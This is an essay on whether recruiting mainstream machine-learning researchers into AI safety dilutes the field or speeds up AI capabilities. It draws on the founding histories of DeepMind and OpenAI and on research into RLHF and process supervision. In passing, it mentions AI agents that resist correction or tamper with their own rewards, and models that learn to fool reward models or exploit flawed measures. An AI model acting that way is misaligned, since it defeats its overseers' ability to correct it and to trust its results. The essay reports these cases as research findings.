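# Does recruiting mainstream machine-learning researchers dilute AI safety or speed up AI capabilities?

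## The two worries and what each assumes

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm. Much of it grew out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and the possibility that people would lose control of it. Few people took that possibility seriously at first, and most of them did not build AI systems. Mainstream machine-learning (ML) researchers built those systems. They were academics and company scientists who made programs that learn from data, and their work did not start from any worry about advanced AI. Safety groups have spent years trying to win them over. They call this field-building, and it includes outreach, training programmes, grants, workshops and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems).

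People who worry about AGI disagree about whether field-building helps. One fear is acceleration, in which newcomers, or the publicity that attracts them, add to capabilities research and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. Capabilities research tries to increase what AI systems can do in general, such as reasoning, coding and answering questions. The other fear is dilution, in which a smaller share of the work called "safety" addresses the risks that led people to found the field. Critics tend to raise both fears at once, but evidence against one may not weaken the other.

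### Why safety groups court ML researchers

ML researchers have the skills that experimental safety work needs, and they work at the companies that would have to adopt its results. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs workshops for "top machine learning researchers", AI practitioners and policy experts. According to the page for its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, the aim is to help them understand the risks of advanced AI and find promising research directions. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

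In 2022 one advocate of outreach went as far as proposing a "grand strategy" of recruiting every capabilities researcher into safety until someone solves alignment. The advocate assumed that capabilities research was outpacing safety research and would continue to, because companies were competing with each other, as were the United States and China, and nobody gains by stopping alone. The advocate compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuel and safety research to green energy. The plan was to hold one-to-one conversations, mentor newcomers who would then mentor others, and campaign to make safety work prestigious, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone on pay.

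An obvious objection is that the ML field is too large for recruiting to slow capabilities much. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, in 2019, and the field numbers in the hundreds of thousands if engineers are included. Research may also have logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, and 100 people switch from capabilities to safety. Safety effort grows by about a seventh of a doubling, while capabilities effort shrinks by about one seven-hundredth of a doubling. Outreach then helps safety but barely slows capabilities, so it might as well target students. Advocates answer that fewer than a thousand people drive progress in general capabilities. If the capabilities pool is only 1,000, losing the same 100 people shrinks capabilities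 effort by slightly more than a seventh of a doubling, and the slowdown in capabilities matters as much as the gain in safety.

*Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying about a thousand leading researchers a million dollars each to work on alignment for three months. They would probably make no progress, and the plan relies on this, because researchers who have tried and failed will tell their colleagues that the problem is real.

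The two groups have mixed without any such scheme. On 6 July 2026, nearly 200 people from frontier AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations met in Seoul, alongside the ML conference ICML. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026: What We Learned*, the speakers included Noam Brown of OpenAI, Jiayu Shen of Alibaba and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* had drawn more than 200 people in March. Some of the Seoul talks would have suited an ordinary ML conference. Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich presented a way for a model to keep learning from its users' corrections. The model uses the feedback to work out how it should have answered the first time, then trains on that answer. This brings the model closer to what its users want and also makes a better product. The dispute is partly about where safety research ends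 and capabilities research begins.

### The acceleration argument

The fear that outreach brings dangerous AI sooner needs four things to be true:

1. Outreach brings more people or money into advanced AI.
2. Much of their work raises capabilities.
3. That progress would not have come anyway at about the same time.
4. The harm of earlier capabilities exceeds the gain in safety.

Recruiting someone who already builds frontier models into AI safety adds nobody to the industry. The worry about speeding up capabilities is strongest when the message reaches people outside the industry, such as students, investors and would-be founders. Some listeners take a warning that AGI will be powerful enough to be dangerous as a reason to pursue it. Critics cite the origins of DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

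Whether safety work raises capabilities depends partly on what "capabilities" means. *When is AI safety research harmful?* distinguishes what a system can do from how well people can use it to get what they want. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it far more useful without changing its underlying abilities. A company might then release an unsafe system sooner, or release one it would otherwise have withheld. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, in the organisation's summary of the Seoul workshop, names reliability as one of the main obstacles to real-world use of AI. If he is right, making systems more reliable also speeds up their adoption. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped to develop and that companies used to build chatbots.

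A common defence is that someone else would have done the same work soon afterwards. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this, arguing that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 per cent should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up public progress. This argument concerns the burden of proof and doesn't settle the size of the effect. If a rival would have published the same method a month later, the safety researcher has brought AGI forward by about a month at most, but the figure could be years if nobody else was looking for it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had done something else, so historical evidence on how soon others would have done the work will always be weak.

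Outreach can still be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI capabilities. An increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research is called a capability externality. Defenders of a project that has one hope for differential safety progress, which improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Suppose that outreach brings AGI forward by *a* months and an adequate solution to alignment forward by *b* months. Outreach does net harm when *a* > *b*, because what matters is the gap between the two dates. If outreach brought AGI forward by two months and the solution forward by six, it would be worthwhile.

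Nobody can supply those figures at present. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, told the Seoul audience that the field can hardly tell whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) offer a cautious rule for the meantime. Because alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value, they advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

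### The dilution argument

Dilution needs no claim about speed. It runs as follows:

1. Newcomers choose tractable, publishable problems.
2. The "safety" label and the money follow them.
3. The hardest problems lose share, or the field's standards fall.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave a very bleak version of the dilution worry. He wrote that almost everyone in AI safety is there to work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He argued that the field cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. He also doubted that paying established geniuses from other fields $5 million each would help. They proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and they may do worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be visible, even if humanity needed it elsewhere, and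 they probably lack the rare ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted. He thought that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have better odds than someone off the street. He also saw more hope, though not much, in a scheme that separated large, credibly promised rewards for good work already done from advances to people who might do it later. He added that in a world that survives, half of the people going into string theory would have moved to alignment and made real progress there. So his objection is to hiring outsiders for their reputations when almost nobody can judge their work. The version of *AGI Ruin* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute last updated in May 2025 drops the passage on geniuses but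 keeps the one about a billion dollars of noise. Yudkowsky's prediction of what the money would buy matches the one in the million-dollar proposal, but the two positions differ on whether anyone would learn anything from a thousand failures.

This is one man's judgment of the field, not based on a count of projects, but others acted on similar views. *AI safety undervalues founders* is an essay by a leader of MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under safety mentors. It describes an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building" and grantmakers who sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. The essayist thinks this was a mistake, because grantmakers and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate, and funders can slow growth later if they must. The essayist also argues that growth need not lower the average ability of people in the field, since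 most able people are still outside it.

A critic replied in the comments that some rejected people have built an identity around membership, so they stay and press the field to weaken its judgment so that they can get in. The two then argued over MATS, where the acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The essayist cited this as evidence of rising standards, but the critic said that growing pressure on those standards would produce the same figures. The critic also had the impression that half of recent participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The essayist denied that, but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about skill in ML research and less about knowledge of safety strategy, and considered this a good thing. That concession is stronger evidence than the disputed impression, because it comes close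 to what the dilution argument predicts and was made by someone who welcomes the change.

However, the share of researchers working on the hardest problems can fall even as their number grows. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, and the number working on the hardest problems rises from 50 to 100, their share drops from half to a tenth. This does harm only if the other 900 hinder work on those problems. They would most likely do this by influencing later newcomers. A student who would have taken up a hard problem after meeting the original 50 now learns the field mostly from the 900.

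### Where the two worries come apart

Either worry can come true without the other. A donor who reads about the dangers of AGI might finance a company to build it first, in the hope of building it carefully. Capabilities could then arrive earlier with no change in the mix of safety research. Alternatively, several hundred academics might start to describe their studies of small image classifiers as "safety" and win grants for them. The share of safety work that bears on AGI would then fall, without any frontier model improving.

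Both worries apply to safetywashing, which means presenting capabilities work as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" looks for it using a benchmark's capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation, across a set of models, between the benchmark's scores and a measure of general capabilities.

Keeping the two worries separate also helps in judging a reply that defenders of outreach make to both. Even if recruits from capabilities research do only "fake" alignment work, which avoids the hard problems, they have stopped building stronger AI. AGI then comes a little later, and people doing real alignment work get more time. The case against outreach therefore holds in general only if recruits do fake alignment work *and* that work advances capabilities faster than deliberate capabilities research does. That is a lot to assume, because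 the insights that would help capabilities most, into how to give a system goals or read its inner workings, seem likely to come from the hard problems that fake work avoids.

This answers blanket opposition, but it is a weaker argument when the recruits come from outside capabilities research. A mathematics student who would never have worked on AI takes nothing away from capabilities research by joining a safety group. Even when an engineer leaves a company, the company can refill the post. The reply also does not address the student who meets the 900. Its defenders answer that a lower success rate among many more recruits can still produce more real alignment researchers. That holds only if recruiters do not have to turn increasingly to people who are unlikely to grasp the problem, and a field that has grown in the wrong way is hard to shrink.

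### What counts as the core of safety

The worry about dilution assumes that AI safety has a core, but researchers do not agree on what it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, covers technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which could include a good deal of ordinary ML. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a narrower definition in order to criticise what it leaves out. It defines safety as research that aligns, interprets or secures highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Under this definition, most research on social bias counts as "AI ethics", though the paper acknowledges that this result follows partly from how it defined safety.

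Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a very broad definition of the field. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on bias and privacy counts as well as work on catastrophe. They think many safety researchers would endorse this definition but act on a narrower one. They defend the broad definition by its consequences, arguing that a field's boundaries affect whom researchers read, what they prioritise and which experts governments hear, and that a broad definition lets people compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits.

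Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed published AI safety research. They searched two academic databases for AI papers with forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, added others by following up 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383. The most common of the eight types of risk they found was noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when training data is mislabelled or an image is corrupted. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covered papers on existential risk and on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk.

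Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed engineering is presented as work on safe AI. It doesn't show that established ML topics were the bulk of safety research all along and that people worried about AGI narrowed the label, which would mean the dilution argument has the history backwards. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out, their search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of AGI takes place. Some search terms are also ambiguous. Statisticians call a method "robust" when it tolerates outliers, so a search for that word will find papers about outliers. The reviewers discarded papers that stated no clear need for safe AI, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

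Kasirzadeh also addresses the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to AI far more capable than people. She answers that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that decades of learning from failures turned early aircraft inspections into today's airworthiness rules. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky here is about more than the definition of "safety". He expects that the first major failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. People who expect many survivable failures have little reason to mind if newcomers start with mislabelled data and move on to harder problems later. The field's growth will still alarm those who expect no second chance, however safety is defined, because they think too few people are working on one particular problem and a broader definition does not change that number.

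## Did publicity about AGI help to start DeepMind and OpenAI?

Critics who fear that outreach brings dangerous AI sooner usually cite DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. People who wrote and spoke about AGI, Yudkowsky above all, helped bring about both companies. They made people enthusiastic about AGI, introduced founders to investors, and warned of the danger, but the usual account does not separate these three activities. Safety groups today mostly give warnings, so it matters how much the warnings contributed to the founding of the two companies.

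### DeepMind's first investor

*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, starts the story in 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk that Legg credits with making him take superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously. Legg came away with something closer to enthusiasm than to fear. Yudkowsky still wanted to hasten superintelligence at the time, and only later came to see it as a mortal danger.

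Legg also credits Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in about 2001. He named it in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* when Dwarkesh Patel asked how he had come so early to forecast AGI around 2028. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them, and that in the 2020s researchers could train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Kurzweil's influence on Legg makes Yudkowsky's talk look less essential, but it isn't evidence that publicity was unimportant, because Kurzweil publicized AGI too.

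In Hagey's account, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI, and Thiel later invested $2.25 million in DeepMind. LittleSis, which tracks connections between powerful people, describes the Summit as Yudkowsky's conference, funded by Thiel.

Few other investors would have been so receptive. Hassabis told Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, that when he pitched DeepMind in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, "people were quite confused" (McDowell 2026). Thiel was already interested in such ideas. The New Atlantis reported that on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit, he said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". A book review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The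 Infinity Machine* (2026), says Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

Enthusiasm and an introduction therefore mattered most in this part of the story, and worry about the danger played a smaller role. Mallaby writes that Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, and Legg told Patel that he had worried about the safety of AGI well before DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major funder of safety research, also invested, but only in later rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

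### OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind

Warnings did much more to bring about OpenAI. Some came from Hassabis, who told Musk how dangerous AI could become. Musk invested in DeepMind and, according to the *Book review*, boasted of this to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped to prompt Google's purchase. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in 2014 but lost to Google. That August he publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how AI could escape human control. Altman read Bostrom too. He also heard about AI in his talks with Thiel, and in February 2014 he wrote on his blog that it was a trend people were probably ignoring.

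*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' correspondence, which is the clearest evidence of what they wanted. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

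Altman's reasoning shows how a warning about AGI can become a reason to build it when combined with other beliefs. He thought that AGI was dangerous, but also that it was coming regardless and that Google should not own it. Someone who accepted the danger but rejected either of the other beliefs might have paid for safety research or lobbied for regulation instead.

OpenAI's founders mainly distrusted DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Sutskever later wrote to Musk that OpenAI aimed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create one. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo similarly says that Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and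 use the lead to make it safe, and that OpenAI's founders did not trust him with so much power. Kokotajlo refers to the same emails, so his account adds little independent evidence.

In 2026 Musk and Altman testified about why they helped found OpenAI, after Musk sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. Musk said OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He had wanted "the opposite of Google", which he took to be an open-source non-profit (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Altman said the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy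 businessperson'*).

Both men had reasons to tell it this way. Musk's case relied on the claim that OpenAI had betrayed an altruistic founding purpose, and portraying Musk as the one who wanted control helped Altman's defence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that three days of questioning cast some doubt on Musk's version. The date of the quarrel with Page is also uncertain. Musk put it in 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. The emails are better evidence, since the founders wrote most of them long before anyone went to court. They support the testimony that the founders feared what would happen if Google and DeepMind controlled AGI.

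### Altman's praise and Yudkowsky's regret

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a dig at a critic, but his claim about DeepMind fits Hagey's account. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. In his email proposing the project, Altman mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky, though Yudkowsky's ideas could have reached him through Thiel or Bostrom.

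In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, express regret for their part in how these companies began. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on them, but it does not show how much difference they made.

### Would someone else have built them?

Legg and Hassabis were already looking for Thiel, and Mallaby describes Hassabis approaching him at the Summit, so they would probably have reached him without Yudkowsky's introduction. The Summit itself would have been harder to replace, because it gathered people who took AGI seriously, including a rich investor, at a time when the idea confused other investors. Without it, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, or Hassabis might have had to pitch something more modest.

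The technology was advancing elsewhere anyway. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, but perhaps only "a bit", and that many of the same things "would have happened before too long anyway". He said DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition dataset and contest that drew investment into the field, though DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, did change some minds. Researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had it. Legg has an obvious interest in believing this, but a memo that Sutskever wrote in July 2017 (OpenAI, 2024) supports him. Sutskever argued that neural networks, among the earliest ideas in AI, had been a sound idea from the start and had only lacked modern hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks), Facebook's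 lab had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo.

Those figures make it hard to believe that deep learning would have stalled without Thiel's money, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI had little effect on the pace of progress. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more data and computing power, in about 2019, and so fell behind for a while. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as brute force. If the best-known AGI lab undervalued the method that worked, OpenAI probably brought large language models forward by more than the short delay Legg had in mind. Anthropic is not evidence that someone else would have done the same without OpenAI, because seven former OpenAI leaders founded it.

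OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, so blaming the Summit for both companies relies on a long chain of causes. Suppose there was an even chance that DeepMind would have failed to get started without the Summit, and an even chance that nobody would have founded anything like OpenAI without DeepMind. The chance that the Summit made the difference to OpenAI by this route is then one in four. These figures are invented, but any doubt about an early link also applies to everything that depends on it. Competing AI companies might also have appeared in another way, since other billionaires could have backed a rival to Google for other reasons once AI looked profitable.

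### Were these founders better than the alternatives?

Some people who worry about AGI think this turned out well. They argue that someone was going to build AGI anyway, and that the likely alternatives were finance firms or large technology companies whose leaders had never thought about losing control of it. DeepMind and OpenAI at least began with people who had thought about it. Legg told Patel that DeepMind was the first AGI company, that it always had a safety group, and that the group's papers gave the subject some credibility. But he has also said that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that this person would only work on safety part-time.

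It is also unclear how different the alternative would have been. Google, one of the companies that defenders hoped to avoid, has owned DeepMind since 2014, and OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Hassabis negotiated with Google for binding safety arrangements but eventually gave up on them. He told Mallaby that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing at a critical moment, and that he chose to build trust with Google's leaders instead. The founders' concern may still have influenced whom they hired and what they published, but it did not prevent big companies from gaining control of their technology.

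The more serious complaint is that a second lab created a race. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers together on a single project, so that they would have time to be careful. In 2015 he held a meeting on safety at Musk's company SpaceX and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. According to Mallaby, they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to help launch a competitor. The *Book review* says that AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until seven years later, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime".

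Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His reviewer disagrees, noting that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China. A single project looks unlikely even without OpenAI, since Facebook had its own lab and had tried to buy DeepMind. But a race could have started later, and between companies that were slower to release their models.

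Defenders often compare DeepMind with a careless lab in its place, while critics often compare having two AGI labs with having one. Both could be right. In that case, founding DeepMind made things safer and founding OpenAI made them more dangerous, and the people who talked about AGI would deserve some credit for DeepMind and some blame for OpenAI.

### What this means for recruiting researchers

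Thiel, Musk and Altman were not ML researchers. They brought money and the will to start companies, and they heard about AGI through a public conference, a popular book and conversations among wealthy people. A workshop where ML researchers discuss alignment with each other is unlikely to have the same effect.

However, OpenAI also used its mission to hire ML researchers. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the research community, or at least the part he hoped to hire, and Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and hoped that the goal would matter more. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founding team earned salaries of $275,000 plus some stock, including a raise of $100,000 the day after the launch. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million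 a year from Facebook's lab.

Recruiting also affected what OpenAI published. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that making AI open source might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. So an appeal to the good of humanity drew able researchers into a new capabilities lab and gave the lab a reason to publish its methods. Many of these researchers would have done capabilities research at Google or Facebook anyway, which limits the harm. But safety groups can't assume that a researcher who comes to care about AGI will work on safety.

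DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. TIME reported that Legg often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, yet she works there. The researcher hired part-time in 2013 to work on safety had already published on AGI safety, but he still would not give up capabilities work, for fear of hurting his career. Someone like him needed a field in which safety work was respectable, and field-building is meant to create one.

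The risk of attracting new investors has also shrunk since 2010. One conference could matter then because so few people with money took AGI seriously. By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, and investors no longer needed a safety workshop to learn that AGI might be important.

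## When safety research and its recruits advance capabilities

Safety researchers can speed up AI without founding a company or attracting an investor. Their results may improve AI products, and the people they train may go on to build more powerful AI. Arguments about whether safety results speed up AI usually begin with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

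### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score. This works well in games that keep score. But nobody can write down an exact scoring rule for cleaning a table, and a system trained on a crude rule may earn a high score without doing what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty with the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that conflict with human values. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Legg.

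Their method learns the scoring rule from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

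Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives 73 per cent. The system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model while the person keeps judging new clips. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to reward with a hand-written rule.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some of its members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. One result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it often failed to do what users asked.

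*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team trained InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

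The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the tuned model also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time. RLHF for the large model took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers wanted done.

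The small model did not necessarily know more or reason better than the large one. RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on ordinary text. The gain in safety was also uneven. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But when users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size, because it was better at following instructions.

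This was a capability externality only if usefulness counts as a capability, which researchers disputed online soon after ChatGPT's release. But the acceleration argument depends only on the commercial effect, because profitable products attract investment in stronger models.

### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work by arguing that it is hard to make progress on the difficult problems of alignment before someone has built the simple solution. Several more ambitious proposals also train AI on expensive human judgments, so they need the same machinery. Researchers can learn more about how RLHF will fail by studying a real system than by arguing about an imaginary one. He accepted that RLHF might fail completely once people can no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions.

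He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF themselves as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would make people underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest more abruptly. In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

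A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also doubted that other labs would soon have built their own RLHF systems, since the only other capabilities lab to have done so was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

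The available comparisons do not settle this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, then used RLHF to train its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, though OpenAI may also have changed other things. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of a commercially hopeless product without RLHF, but that relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

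The two sides moved closer once they discussed total AI investment. The critic put the worldwide figure for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano found this plausible and guessed that raising total investment by that much would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic thought that this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Even then, a single year's increase would bring AGI less than five weeks closer. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, a harm that a change in AGI's arrival date does not capture.

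Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it, and if not, they are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. RLHF research was worthwhile if it brought an adequate solution to alignment forward by more than the days or weeks it brought AGI forward. Christiano gave reasons to expect such a gain but did not estimate its size.

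### Process supervision

Process supervision is a more doubtful example of safety research that advanced capabilities, because it is not clear that safety was the motive. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Under outcome supervision, a reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is right, so it also learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Under process supervision, people mark each step until the first mistake. The reward model then estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so three steps at 90 per cent give a score of 73 per cent.

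The team had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The reward model trained with process supervision chose a correct solution to 78 per cent of 500 test problems. On questions from recent mathematics and science exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, process supervision scored 73 per cent and outcome supervision 64 per cent. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and process supervision again did better.

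Lightman and colleagues presented process supervision partly as alignment work. It rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a system rewarded only for results may learn to exploit flaws in how people measure them. Safer methods often make a model perform worse, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance, so Lightman and colleagues said it had a "negative alignment tax" that could encourage companies to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* repeated the claim, but only for mathematics.

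The experiments measured the gain in performance but not in safety. The team did not use the reward model to train GPT-4, so the results don't show whether process supervision would make a model behave better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among ways to enhance capabilities and puts its gain over outcome supervision at about 8 per cent.

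Some of the same people later worked on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, Hunter Lightman's team, MathGen, is now considered instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Lightman told TechCrunch the team had been trying to improve models' mathematical reasoning. He gave a similar account in a Sequoia Capital interview about o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

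It is less clear whether OpenAI used process supervision to train o1. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that the training rewarded desired reasoning steps, but also that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the training. Researchers have also developed a rival approach, in which a program checks only the final result. This is a form of outcome supervision, which Lightman and colleagues had hoped to improve on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking with a program avoids a weakness of process reward models, which are learned judges that a model can learn to fool.

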